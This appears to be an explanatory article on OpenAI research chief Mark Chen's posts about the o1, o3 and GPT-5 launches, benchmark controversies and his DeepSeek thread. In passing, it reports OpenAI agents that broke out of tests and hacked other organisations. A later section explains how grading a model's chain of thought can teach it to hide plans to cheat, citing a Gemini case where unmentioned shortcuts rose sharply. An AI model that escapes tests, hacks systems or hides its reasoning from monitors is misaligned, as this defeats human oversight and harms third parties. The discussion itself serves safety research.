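# Mark Chen's posts on X about OpenAI releases and rival labs

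## Mark Chen and his account on X

Mark Chen is the chief research officer of OpenAI. He posts on X (formerly Twitter) as @markchen90, mostly about OpenAI's new models, their scores in mathematics and programming contests, and the people who build them. He occasionally writes about rival labs. Because Chen directs OpenAI's research, his posts about its new models are closer to company statements than to a researcher's private opinions, even when their tone is informal.

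According to a speaker biography from MIT Technology Review, Chen earned a degree in mathematics with computer science at MIT in 2012, then worked as a quantitative trader at several firms, including Jane Street, where he built machine-learning algorithms for trading shares and futures. He joined OpenAI in 2018. Innovators Under 35's *Mark Chen* (2025), a profile from the same magazine's yearly list of young inventors, credits him with working out how to feed images to the transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models. His approach turned an image's pixels into a series of tokens, the small units in which a transformer reads text, so that the network could treat images as another language. His team tried this first in ImageGPT, in 2020, and then in DALL-E, OpenAI's series of models that generate pictures from written descriptions.

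Chen also led the development of Codex, a model that writes code on request. In May 2025, OpenAI reused the name for an agent that carries out programming tasks by itself, and "Codex" in Chen's posts from that spring refers to the agent.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced both of Chen's big promotions. On 25 September 2024 the company lost its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, its chief research officer, Bob McGrew, and a vice president of research, Barret Zoph. At the end of that day Altman posted on X that Chen would become senior vice president of research and Jakub Pachocki chief scientist, according to Axios' *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart* (2024). On 24 March 2025, Altman named Chen chief research officer, McGrew's old title, in OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025). Chen was to improve the models' capability and safety, and to tie research more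 closely to product development so that results would turn into products faster. The product role matters for anyone reading his account because it gives him a stake in how the public receives a launch.

He still held the post at the end of September 2026, when MIT Technology Review interviewed him about OpenAI agents that had broken out of their tests and hacked other organisations' computers. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised the interview.

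Chen also coaches the US team for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a yearly programming contest for secondary-school students. His X profile lists only this role and his job at OpenAI. When he writes about how an AI system did in a contest, he knows such contests firsthand and is plainly fond of them.

### What the account holds

Chen usually writes quote-posts, adding one to three lines of his own above a colleague's long announcement. In May 2025, for example, Altman announced that Fidji Simo would join OpenAI in a new role, chief executive of applications, and report to him. Altman's 46-word post explained that he would go on running the whole company and give more of his attention to research, computing power and safety. Chen added ten words: "So excited to work with @fidjissimo - she's a product visionary!" His comment added no information about the appointment, but it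 put on record that the head of research welcomed the new head of products, which was probably the point, given his job description.

That wording comes from a page on the site of OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange, which copied six items from Chen's feed between May and July 2025. Four are quote-posts, and two are reposts of other people's text with nothing added by Chen. The page has no replies, but X shows replies under a separate tab, so a copy of the main feed could easily miss them.

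The quote-posts are not all applause. Also in May 2025, Iain Dunning advertised for researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and similar companies who were tired of overhiring and a "lowered talent bar", and offered them New York and a data centre full of new chips. Chen answered that OpenAI did not overhire on research and that some phenomenal people were about to join. He added that he had spent years in trading until the lack of meaning wore him down. (Dunning, evidently, was hiring for a trading firm.)

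OKX shows a number beside each item that appears to be a view count. For the four quote-posts, these range from about 54,000 to 222,000. The highest is for the answer to Dunning, compared with 157,000 for the post announcing a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The gap is weak evidence that the dispute about hiring drew more interest, because the Olympiad post is the newest item on the page and its count was probably still rising when OKX made the copy.

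Six items are too few to show how often Chen writes about each subject. Half of his own texts in OKX's copy are about contests simply because the copy ends in July, when two big contests took place.

### Reasoning models and the words that go with them

Reasoning models come up in both contest posts at OKX and in one of the reposts. They need some explaining because Chen writes for people who already know the vocabulary.

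Language models begin with pre-training. The developer has the model repeatedly guess the next piece of text in a very large collection, adjusting the model slightly after each round so that its guesses improve. After some further training, the model can hold a conversation and answer questions, but it answers immediately, one word after another, without a rough draft.

Suppose someone asks when a meeting will end if it starts at 10:40 and consists of seven 25-minute talks with five-minute breaks between them. An ordinary model that replies at once has to give the time without writing out any steps, and it could easily answer 14:10. A reasoning model first writes something like this: seven talks take 175 minutes and seven breaks would take 35, but there is no break after the last talk, so six breaks take 30, and the total is 205 minutes. It then correctly answers 14:05. The written working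 before the answer is the chain of thought.

An ordinary model will often do something similar if the user asks it to show its steps, but a reasoning model has been trained to do it through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, typically ones whose answers a computer can check, and the training strengthens whatever led to a correct result. Nobody has to write out the ideal working in advance. The model develops a habit such as going back to recount the breaks because doing so helps it reach correct answers.

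OpenAI got its first convincing results of this kind in mid-2023, in a project called "RLSlow". In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that he and a colleague stayed at the office that night, preoccupied less with the benchmark numbers (scores on fixed sets of test questions) than with the thought that they would see machines smarter than themselves in their lifetime. The public first saw this work in 2024 with o1, the earliest model whose launch Chen posted about.

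Reinforcement learning can cost much less than pre-training. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that Chen has also posted about, spent roughly $6 million on a base model and then $294,000, about a twentieth as much, on turning it into its reasoning model R1, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. These figures cover one model from one company, and other developers may divide their spending quite differently.

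A reasoning model can use a lot of computing power to answer a question, because every extra word of working takes more. This is called test-time compute, as distinct from the computing power used to train the model. The meeting puzzle needs a few dozen words of working, while a hard olympiad problem may need hours. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *On DeepSeek’s r1* that R1's chains of thought kept lengthening as its training went on, with no limit in sight. A developer can get better answers through more training or more thinking time per question, and a high score in a launch post may owe a good deal to the extra thinking time. In a joint interview with Pachocki, *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (2025), Chen contrasted OpenAI's GPT models, which responded instantly, with its o-series, which thought for a long time. GPT-5 was the company's attempt to put both into one product.

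Distillation means training a smaller or cheaper model on a stronger model's outputs. If those outputs include worked solutions to many thousands of problems, the smaller model can learn by imitation and skip most of the trial and error. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models. Its licence also lets others train new models on R1's outputs, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*.

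DeepSeek let users read R1's chain of thought, whereas OpenAI had hidden o1's. One of the two reposts at OKX is a colleague's argument for hiding it. The colleague argues that if the chain of thought is part of the product, the company will come under pressure to train it to look presentable, which would make it a less reliable sign of what the model is doing. If it stays hidden and training doesn't shape it, researchers can still read it to check the model's intent. Chen reposted this without comment, so it is fair to say he wanted people to see it, but not to quote any of it as his own words.

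### Posts and his other public words

Chen also speaks at events and on podcasts, gives interviews to journalists and writes to his staff, and a news story may quote him from any of these. The source matters because, of his public statements, only his posts are written by him for anyone to read, published when he chooses, and open to as much revision as he likes beforehand.

In an interview, unlike a post, somebody else asks the questions and decides what to print. In a September 2026 exchange about the hacking incidents, Chen told MIT Technology Review, "I do kind of reject the premise", according to Newsroom America. The remark opens a long, rambling sentence of a kind people rarely type, so it would be unfair to parse it as closely as a written claim. Most readers of that summary also got it at two removes. Chen's interviews and posts can't be told apart by subject. In *OpenAI's Research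 Playbook* (2026), he discussed scaling laws, the future of pre-training and the bet on reasoning, all familiar from his feed, while cooking with his hosts. His line that Meta "went after a lot of people quite unsuccessfully" reads like a post, but it comes from an interview on which Fortune (2025) based a story about Meta's efforts to hire OpenAI's researchers.

Remarks on stage are meant for a smaller audience than posts on X, at least at first. In September 2025, Chen spoke at a summit that the investment firm Anti Fund held at a ranch owned by Jake Paul. The hosts later put the session online as *Leaked AI secrets at Anti Fund Summit* (2025) and told viewers that one usually had to be in the room to hear such things. Despite the word "Leaked" in the title, the hosts released their own recording, but Chen had been speaking to the people in the room.

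A few months earlier, one of Chen's messages did leak. After Meta hired several OpenAI researchers, he wrote to staff on the company's Slack, and WIRED obtained the message. *'I’ll fight to keep every one of you'* (Ngo, 2025) dates it to 28 June 2025. Chen wrote that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". The Decoder reported that he also said he and Altman were working around the clock to talk to people with offers, and that OpenAI was "recalibrating" its pay.

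Chen's answer to Dunning, about six weeks before the memo, was also about whether OpenAI could attract and keep good researchers. He was breezy in that public reply, saying that phenomenal people were on their way and that the work was more fulfilling than trading, whereas in the private memo he was alarmed and talked about money. Part of the difference comes from the recent losses to Meta that prompted the memo, and part surely comes from the audience. A head of research who answers a rival recruiter in front of a couple of hundred thousand people is not going to tell them that he is worried about keeping his staff. The posts are therefore good evidence of what Chen wanted outsiders to believe about OpenAI, but weaker evidence of what he thought at the time.

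The record of Chen's posts outside X is thin. OKX has six items. Most of the others are available only in news stories, newsletters and forum threads that reproduced them while people were arguing about them, so the record over-represents launches, contests and disputes. Chen's more ordinary posts, such as the welcome to Simo, are mostly not copied.

When Chen quotes another post, OKX's copy gives the date of the quoted post but not of his own text, so his comment on Simo can be dated only to 8 May 2025 or later. For reposts, OKX omits the original author's name. Only a short label above the long passage on chains of thought, in Finnish on this copy, shows that someone else wrote it.

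## The launch posts on o1, o3 and GPT-5

No text of Chen's posts on the launches of o1, o3 and GPT-5 has turned up outside X. OKX's copy of his feed starts after o3's release and stops before GPT-5's, so it also doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's other 2026 models. Most of his surviving comments on these launches are spoken, because he helped present o3 and GPT-5 on OpenAI's livestreams and reporters quoted him from there. The launch posts reproduced on other people's pages are mainly by his colleagues.

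OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024. It previewed o3 on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025, and GPT-5 followed on 7 August. At each launch, OpenAI argued that reasoning gives developers a new way to improve a model besides pre-training a bigger one. Chen told viewers of the GPT-5 livestream that reasoning was central to the company's programme to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities).

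OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, the announcement of o1, supported the argument with two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, an invitational mathematics exam for American secondary-school students. Accuracy rises with the computing power used for reinforcement learning on one chart, and with the time the model spends thinking on the other. Both charts use a logarithmic scale for computing power, so a steady climb means that each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the computing power. If ten times the power adds ten points, for example, the next ten points require a hundred times the original amount.

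Jason Wei, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in a December 2024 post that o3 had followed o1 by only three months, whereas pre-training produced a new model every year or two. Mowshowitz (2024), in *o3, Oh My*, reproduced the post and put the real gap at four or five months, because OpenAI had announced o1 after safety testing and o3 before it. He also doubted that the company could repeat the improvement many times, since a large part of it came from running the model at a cost of over $1,000 per task.

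### What OpenAI showed in December 2024

o3 is a good test of the argument because, by OpenAI's account, the company built it by doing more of the same. Nat McAleese, another researcher there, posted that o1 was "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and that o3 came from scaling up that training.

OpenAI reported that o3 scored 96.7% on AIME, compared with 83.3% for o1. If the test was the usual two 15-question papers from one year, o3 answered 29 of the 30 questions correctly and o1 answered 25, which left almost no room for the exam to measure further improvement.

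Scores on FrontierMath had far more room to rise. Epoch AI, a research institute, had launched this benchmark of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems only that November, and the mathematician Terence Tao expected it to remain too hard for AI for at least several years. Chen said on the livestream that everything else available scored under 2%, but "with o3 in aggressive test-time compute settings, we're able to get over 25%", according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, a reprint of a TechCrunch report. Tamay Besiroglu, who announced a harder set of FrontierMath problems the next day, had not expected a score like that until the end of 2025.

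The result that drew the most argument was on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy, but language models had only gone from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the puzzles, tested o3 on 100 that it keeps out of public view and presented the scores on the livestream with Altman and Chen. The figures below are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), with costs based on prices it updated later.

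| | Cheaper run | Expensive run |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at each puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens for all 100 puzzles | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |

A single attempt works out to about 56,000 tokens in both runs. The expensive run used roughly 172 times the computing power because it made more attempts. It failed about half as many puzzles, 12 or 13 in a hundred instead of 24. ARC Prize estimates that a person would do the work for about $5 a puzzle.

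In ARC Prize's analysis, François Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough and argued that no amount of extra computing power would have got GPT-4 there. Chollet had created the puzzles in 2019 and spent years pointing out what language models could not do, so his analysis is strong support for the claim of a new way to improve models. But he also reported that a large ensemble of low-compute, specialised programs from a public competition had reached 81% on another hidden set of ARC puzzles, which shows that high scores on ARC-AGI-1 did not require a general reasoner.

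### The objections

ARC Prize also disclosed that OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training set, which Mowshowitz estimated at two or three hundred puzzles. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies' claims, said this raised serious questions about the announcement. Rythm Garg of OpenAI replied that the puzzles were a tiny fraction of o3's training data, that nobody had tuned the final model for ARC, and that the team had not trained it with ARC in mind. Mowshowitz mostly sided with OpenAI. Earlier record-holders had trained on much more ARC-like material, and he thought any developer would routinely use a training set.

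He is right that this wasn't cheating, since the scored puzzles were not in the training set. But people were excited that o3 could solve puzzles unlike any it had seen, so it matters that it had trained on a few hundred examples of the format. ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without the ARC training, so nobody outside OpenAI could say how much of the 75.7% depended on that training. OpenAI's better reply is that o3 also improved on other tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 87.7%, compared with 78% for o1.

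Mike Bober-Irizar raised a subtler objection. He noticed that language models do much worse on ARC puzzles with bigger grids, while people do not. When he enlarged the puzzles without changing their solutions, o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, solved 80% fewer. Perhaps o3 was the first model able to track a whole grid accurately, in which case part of its improvement on ARC had little to do with reasoning. Roon, a pseudonymous poster who was defending o3 in the same argument, agreed that the puzzles were hard because of perception.

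The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* recounts how OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath became public on the day o3 was announced. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to both problems and solutions except for a holdout set. Epoch admitted that it had not been clear enough about this. Access does not prove that OpenAI trained on the problems. But McAleese had just posted that FrontierMath was "strongly guaranteed uncontaminated", and outsiders had to rely on OpenAI for that guarantee even though it had access to the answers.

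### The o3 that people could use

Epoch tested the released o3 and published its results on 18 April 2025, according to Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*. The score was around 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful internal set-up, given the model more test-time compute, or run a different selection of problems: 180 from November 2024, whereas Epoch used 290 from February 2025. (gizmotechguru (2025), in *Behind the Numbers*, quotes the explanation.)

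The different selection of problems can't explain the whole gap if the later set contains the earlier one. If o3 had solved a quarter of the earlier 180 problems, or 45, and none of the 110 added ones, it would still have scored about 15% on the larger set. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the computing power, the set-up or the model itself.

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was not the version from December. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives the released model's scores on ARC-AGI-1 as 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder sequel to the puzzles, it scored under 3%. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* puts even GPT-5, at its high setting, at only 65.7% on ARC-AGI-1 that August, which is ten points below o3's cheaper December run.

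One reason is probably that OpenAI was now selling something quick and broadly useful. In its April announcement, quoted in *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (Willison, 2025), OpenAI stressed that the models could search the web, run code and make images while they reasoned, and typically answer in under a minute.

Chen's statement on the livestream was accurate. He said the 25% result was internal and took aggressive settings, and BusinessGhana notes that OpenAI's December material also included a lower figure, which matched what Epoch later found. But a viewer who knew nothing about test-time compute would have expected 25% from the product. His broader claim about reasoning held up better. The public model scored 10% where its predecessors scored 2%, and 53% where GPT-4o scored 5%, which is a large improvement.

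The scores are now out of date. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 on a revised version of Tier 4, the harder set that Besiroglu had announced, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. The best score when the tier launched in July 2025 was about 5%.

### The repost about hidden reasoning

A model can produce 56,000 tokens of reasoning in one attempt at a puzzle, so it matters whether anyone can read that reasoning and trust it. In mid-July 2025 Chen reposted an argument by his colleague Pachocki (2025) for hiding the reasoning from users. In a copy of Pachocki's own feed, the text appears above a 16 July post by Bowen Baker, who called monitoring models' reasoning a powerful but fragile tool for overseeing AI.

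Pachocki's argument depends on what the training rewards. A reasoning model starts out writing its reasoning in ordinary language because it learned from human text. If reinforcement learning scores only the final answer, a model that plans to cheat gains nothing by leaving the plan out of its written reasoning. If the developer adds a reward model, a second model that grades the written reasoning, the first model loses points whenever a plan to cheat appears there. It can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without writing down the plan, and the training does not distinguish between the two.

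Hiding a model's raw reasoning keeps OpenAI from being drawn into grading it to please customers. Pachocki wrote that this rationale had shaped the company's reasoning models since o1-preview. He hoped to train models that explain themselves well to users, while leaving the raw reasoning ungraded so that it could be checked occasionally. Hidden reasoning is also harder for a rival to distil, but Pachocki does not mention this motive.

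Baker had already worked on experiments in which grading the chain of thought could teach a model to conceal its intentions. In October 2026 Google described a similar case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During a training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, so the model would have seemed to be taking fewer shortcuts to anyone reading only its reasoning, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

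That strongly supports Pachocki's concern about the danger of grading, but it is less reassuring about ungraded reasoning. The starting figure of 11.2% suggests that a model may leave some shortcuts out of its notes even without pressure to do so. Anthropic raised this general worry in its work on reasoning models, where it warned that the written steps may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), published the same month as the repost, advises researchers not to treat a chain of thought as a sufficient explanation without further checks, such as altering a model's internal activity to see whether the answer changes. Pachocki's post does not really conflict with this, since he wrote of the "potential" of faithful reasoning and said OpenAI was still increasing its research on it.

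### GPT-5 and the choice of model

By the summer of 2025, ChatGPT users had to choose a model from a menu, such as GPT-4o for speed or o3 for reasoning. According to AIwire (2025), Chen said at the launch that GPT-5 "eliminates this choice" and would think "just the perfect amount" for each question. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) described GPT-5 as a unified system in which a router would sort incoming questions and make the choice for the user.

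Chen had a sensible reason for wanting a router. In a launch-day interview, he said that many people had never switched from GPT-4o to o3, according to TBPN Digest's *Mark Chen on GPT-5's reasoning leap, tool use* (2025). Those users did not know, or did not care, that a reasoning model was one click away. A router could give them one when their question required it.

Users still had a choice of models, however. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, Mowshowitz listed several released at once, including GPT-5, GPT-5-Thinking and GPT-5-Pro, and said they caused a lot of confusion. Later in the series, Mowshowitz judged GPT-5-Thinking a substantial upgrade over o3, but the fast GPT-5 not much better than GPT-4o apart from its personality. If that is right, the result still depended heavily on which model answered, and users who let the router choose could easily get the weaker one.

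Plenty of users also disliked losing the model they knew. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu at the launch, and within days it restored the model for paying subscribers. The reading list in *‘GPT-5’ directory* includes an article with "Launch Fiasco" in its title and an instalment by Mowshowitz on "the Resurrection of GPT-4o". Many of the people asking for GPT-4o back wanted its manner, an attachment Chen had not allowed for in his launch-day interview. He had talked about speed and quality of reasoning, and said OpenAI was reluctant to chase daily users because doing so rewards flattery over accuracy.

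Later releases moved further from the promise. GPT-5.1 came as Instant, Thinking and Auto. Instant could decide whether to think, and Auto chose between the other two. Willison found this, if anything, more confusing than GPT-5's arrangement. In August 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) announced a slider that gave Plus and Pro subscribers their choice back by letting them set how much effort ChatGPT puts into a response. Users on the free and cheapest plans got a new default model for everyday chats. Chen's idea more or less survived for people who never touched the menu.

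### Whom reporters quoted

Press coverage of these launches quoted Chen's spoken remarks. BusinessGhana's reprint quoted his FrontierMath remark from the December livestream, and AIwire quoted his remark about choice from the August one, alongside one by Altman from the same event. Other stories quoted the company more than any one person. Fortune (2025) took GPT-5's accuracy and benchmark scores from OpenAI's research blog. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI debuts new ‘reasoning’ models and coding agent*, attributed to OpenAI the claim that o3 and o4-mini were its most capable models yet.

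Posts mattered more in the newsletters. For the December announcement, Mowshowitz reproduced a post by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, calling o3 a breakthrough, along with McAleese's long thread of results and Garg's answers to the critics. A reporter on deadline can quote a livestream, but a newsletter writer following an argument needs posts from the people replying to it, and Garg was the one replying about ARC's training set.

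AIwire misdescribed a remark Chen made on stage about GPT-5. It said ChatGPT had until then routed simple questions to fast models and hard ones to slow models, and that GPT-5 would end this. In the quotation in the next paragraph, Chen says that users had been choosing between the models themselves and that GPT-5 would do this for them.

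## What he wrote about DeepSeek, Google and Meta

Chen's posts on OpenAI's launches are not available outside X, but his full thread on DeepSeek is. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download, on 20 January 2025. A week later, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 16.91% in a day, as investors wondered whether AI would need as many chips as they had assumed.

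Mowshowitz reproduced the thread that same week in *DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday*. Chen congratulated DeepSeek on an "o1-level reasoning model" and wrote that its research paper showed it had "independently found some of the core ideas" that OpenAI had found on the way to o1. But he thought the outside response was "somewhat overblown, especially in narratives around cost".

Chen defended that judgement in the rest of the thread. He argued that a developer with both pre-training and reasoning has two ways to reach a given capability, and so can reach it more cheaply. It can also put more computing power into both, which OpenAI meant to do "aggressively". As research on distillation matured, he added, cutting costs and raising capabilities were becoming "increasingly decoupled". A company that can run a model cheaply, especially if users accept slow answers, cannot necessarily build a better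 one. He ended by promising cheaper service, and better models that quarter and through the year.

His colleagues said much the same that week. Sam Altman called R1 impressive for its price, promised much better models from OpenAI, and said that more computing power mattered more than ever. Stephen McAleer, a researcher at OpenAI, asked readers to imagine what a reasoning model could do with a lot of computing power if it did so well with a little. OpenAI spends heavily on chips, so it had an obvious interest in saying that computing power still mattered. Chen's thread is the most useful of these posts because it gives reasons that readers can check.

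### Two ways to improve a model

Scaling up both pre-training and reinforcement learning can be cheaper than scaling up one alone because each brings diminishing returns. Suppose a model's score rises ten points each time its developer increases spending on either method tenfold, and the developer has spent $1 million on each so far. To gain 20 points from pre-training alone, it must raise that budget to $100 million. To gain ten points from each method, it must raise both budgets to $10 million, for a total of $20 million.

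DeepSeek's spending is consistent with this. The reinforcement learning that produced R1 cost about a twentieth as much as the base model, and the improvement was large because developers had only just started spending on that stage. If so, R1 was cheap partly because of its timing, since the first gains from a new method cost less than later ones.

But the figure that frightened investors, about $5.6 million, was DeepSeek's estimate of the cost of training V3, the base model it later turned into R1. Chen's point about combining two methods can't explain why V3 itself was cheap. DeepSeek had found ways to do ordinary training efficiently, and Mowshowitz credits part of this to how closely it had fitted its software to its own cluster of chips.

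Mowshowitz had a better argument against the number (which he rounds to $5.5 million). It was what the computing power for training V3 would have cost to rent. It left out:

- the price of the cluster DeepSeek actually used, which was much higher
- the further training that turned V3 into R1
- the engineers' pay and the work of finding out how to do all this
- the cost of assembling the data

The further training was cheap. The $5.6 million is misleading as the price of creating R1 because it leaves out the cost of the cluster and the people. Mowshowitz still thought DeepSeek had worked very cheaply compared with its competitors. The mistake was to compare the rental price of one training run with another company's whole budget. So Chen was right that people had exaggerated the cost story, though largely for reasons he did not give.

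Fortune (2025) quoted Ted Mortonson, a technology strategist at the investment bank Baird, who also considered the reaction overblown. Mortonson doubted that DeepSeek could have built its model with the reduced-capacity chips it said it had used, but Chen did not question DeepSeek's account in his thread. In *The 8 things most people missed about DeepSeek*, Gary Marcus (2025), who rarely agrees with OpenAI, wrote that R1 was no smarter than earlier models, just cheaper to train. This is close to Chen's distinction between cost and capability.

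The claim that both methods can be scaled up further was less controversial among people who build models. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that a better algorithm bends the curve relating performance to computing power, while more computing power moves a developer further along it. The journalist Karen Hao had written that DeepSeek showed relentless scaling was far from the best way to develop AI. One reply pointed out that DeepSeek's V3 was among the largest models by number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a neural network) and had trained on a huge amount of text. DeepSeek had therefore also scaled up, though it spent less money doing so.

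### Whether cheaper also means better

Chen's claim about distillation is the most interesting part of the thread, and the easiest to dispute. There was good evidence for it at the time. According to Mowshowitz, R1 showed that about 800,000 samples of good reasoning were enough to turn another model into a reasoning model. Alex Dimakis reported beating o1-preview, the first public version of o1, with only 17,000. Once a strong model exists, others can reproduce much of its ability with few resources. But somebody still has to build the strong model first, and copying doesn't teach anyone how to do that. According to the newsletter China Talk, which Mowshowitz quotes, a "chaser" needs a tenth of the computing power that a pioneer needs.

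Chen's aside about slow answers makes sense too, because a provider can lower the cost of each request by processing many together on the same chips, but users then wait longer. DeepSeek briefly offered R1 free and very fast, until demand overloaded the service. Mowshowitz then realised that speed had been a key part of why he loved it. A low price on its own is weak evidence that a service is good, and even weaker evidence that the company is good at research.

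Mowshowitz objected that "serve faster and cheaper" and "get better answers" seem closely linked, since anyone who makes a reasoning model's thinking cheaper can have it think more for the same money.

In another invented case, a user will pay $1 per question, the model costs 10 cents per attempt, and a computer can check whether an answer is right. If the model solves a certain problem in 5% of its attempts, ten attempts give it a 40% chance of solving it at least once. If the provider then cuts the cost of an attempt to 1 cent, the same dollar buys 100 attempts and the chance rises above 99%, even though the model is no smarter.

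For a harder problem, which the same model solves once in 100,000 attempts, the price cut raises the chance of success only from 0.01% to 0.1%, which the user would hardly notice. A better model that solved this problem in 5% of attempts would have a 40% chance of success even at the old price.

So Mowshowitz is right about problems the model can already sometimes solve, which probably include most of what people pay for. Chen's point still holds for the rest, where cheap attempts are a poor substitute for a better model. Even o3's expensive run on ARC-AGI-1 left one puzzle in eight unsolved. The example also favors cheap attempts, because for many questions no computer can pick out the right answer from a hundred candidates. Mowshowitz more or less accepts the distinction. He says there is a real difference between buying ten times as many tokens to think with and making the model smarter,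 "Or at least I think there is."

OpenAI's prices in 2026 complicate the word "decoupled". On 30 July the company cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model in that family, by 80%. A day earlier it had disclosed that GPT-5.6 had helped optimise the systems that serve OpenAI's models (Moyo, 2026, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 costs amid AI price war*). *OpenAI突然宣布：GPT-5.6大幅降价，2折起售* (Jiang, 2026), a Chinese report on the same cuts, says the savings were 20% of serving costs and that token generation became over 15% more efficient.

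Here a more capable model made service cheaper, a link Chen did not mention in his thread. The effect may not have been very large. Even if the two savings compound fully, they reduce costs by about 30%, so most of an 80% price cut must have come from other improvements or thinner margins. Moyo's headline calls it a price war.

The next family of models was both cheaper and better. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Luna went on sale on 22 September at $0.50 per million output tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna had cost $1.20 since July's price cut, and $6 before it. The new model also beat GPT-5.6 Luna on benchmarks. OpenAI credited improvements in how it runs its models. Buyers of the cheaper models would have seen cost and capability improve together, as Mowshowitz expected.

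None of this refutes Chen's narrower claim that serving models cheaply doesn't imply an ability to build better ones. GPT-6 Luna is still weaker than GPT-6 Astra, the flagship released earlier that month. DeepSeek is a better test because the claim was about it. In a chart OpenAI published with the July cuts, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less per task than most leading models but scored about 44 on an index of general ability from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.6 Luna scored over 50, at about five cents per task. OpenAI chose the chart to sell Luna. Still, eighteen months after the thread, DeepSeek was competing on price and had not taken the lead in capability.

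### "Independently found"

In the same week that Chen credited DeepSeek with independent discoveries, OpenAI said it was looking into signs that DeepSeek had improperly distilled OpenAI's models. On a quick reading, the two statements seem to conflict.

The two statements do not strictly conflict, because Chen was writing about ideas and OpenAI about data. DeepSeek could have worked out by itself how to train a reasoning model with reinforcement learning and still have trained one of its models on OpenAI's outputs. Chen also credited DeepSeek with independently finding only "some" of the core ideas, and OpenAI said only that distillation might have happened.

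The two matters are harder to separate in practice. Reinforcement learning can reward a right answer only if the model sometimes produces one. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* reports that V3's base version was already more accurate than GPT-4o on the reasoning problems. It also cites a researcher named Kambhampati, who explains that if the right answer is already among a model's 15 most likely guesses, training can move it to the top. V3 may have guessed well partly because of its training data. DeepSeek's researchers later wrote in Nature that the web text used to train it could have unintentionally included outputs from OpenAI's or other companies' models.

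That is a modest admission, since ChatGPT's answers were all over the web by then and any company collecting text there would have picked some up. But it means DeepSeek's method could be entirely its own while the model it started from was trained partly on text from OpenAI's models. Outsiders can't easily check how much that text contributed, or whether DeepSeek collected all of it by accident.

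Some people that January thought the public web had played an even larger role. A poster called Thebes argued that DeepSeek's method was fairly obvious and that other labs had tried it without much success. Thebes's theory was that the method now worked because people had since posted chains of thought all over the internet, so a model trained on recent text already had some idea of how to reason in steps. Another poster, Prithviraj, who had run similar experiments since 2019, disagreed and thought that base models had simply improved. On either view, DeepSeek deserves credit for making a known idea work, and Chen's phrase "independently found" makes that sound a little more like invention.

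Chen's verb was also too strong. He wrote that the paper "demonstrates" independent discovery, but a paper can only describe what its authors did, and it can't show where they got the idea. Nor could readers compare the two companies' methods for themselves, since OpenAI had not published a full account of how it trained o1. The compliment doubled as a claim that OpenAI had got there first, and people had to take that part on trust. (It probably had. o1 came out four months before R1.)

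No news story quoting the thread has turned up, so it is unclear which half the press preferred. Mowshowitz put the whole thread under the heading "OpenAI Offers Its Congratulations", next to Altman's post, but in his own comments he starts with cost and doesn't discuss the congratulations.

### Gemini 3, and a remark on a podcast

No text of a post by Chen about Google's Gemini models has turned up either, including from November 2025, when he had most reason to write one. Google released Gemini 3 in the middle of that month and reported that it scored well above OpenAI's best model on a range of tests. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, announced on X that he was giving up ChatGPT for Gemini 3 after three years of daily use. Altman told his staff that improving ChatGPT was now a "code red". In *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, Goldman (2025) notes that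 Google's chief executive had declared a code red three years earlier because of ChatGPT.

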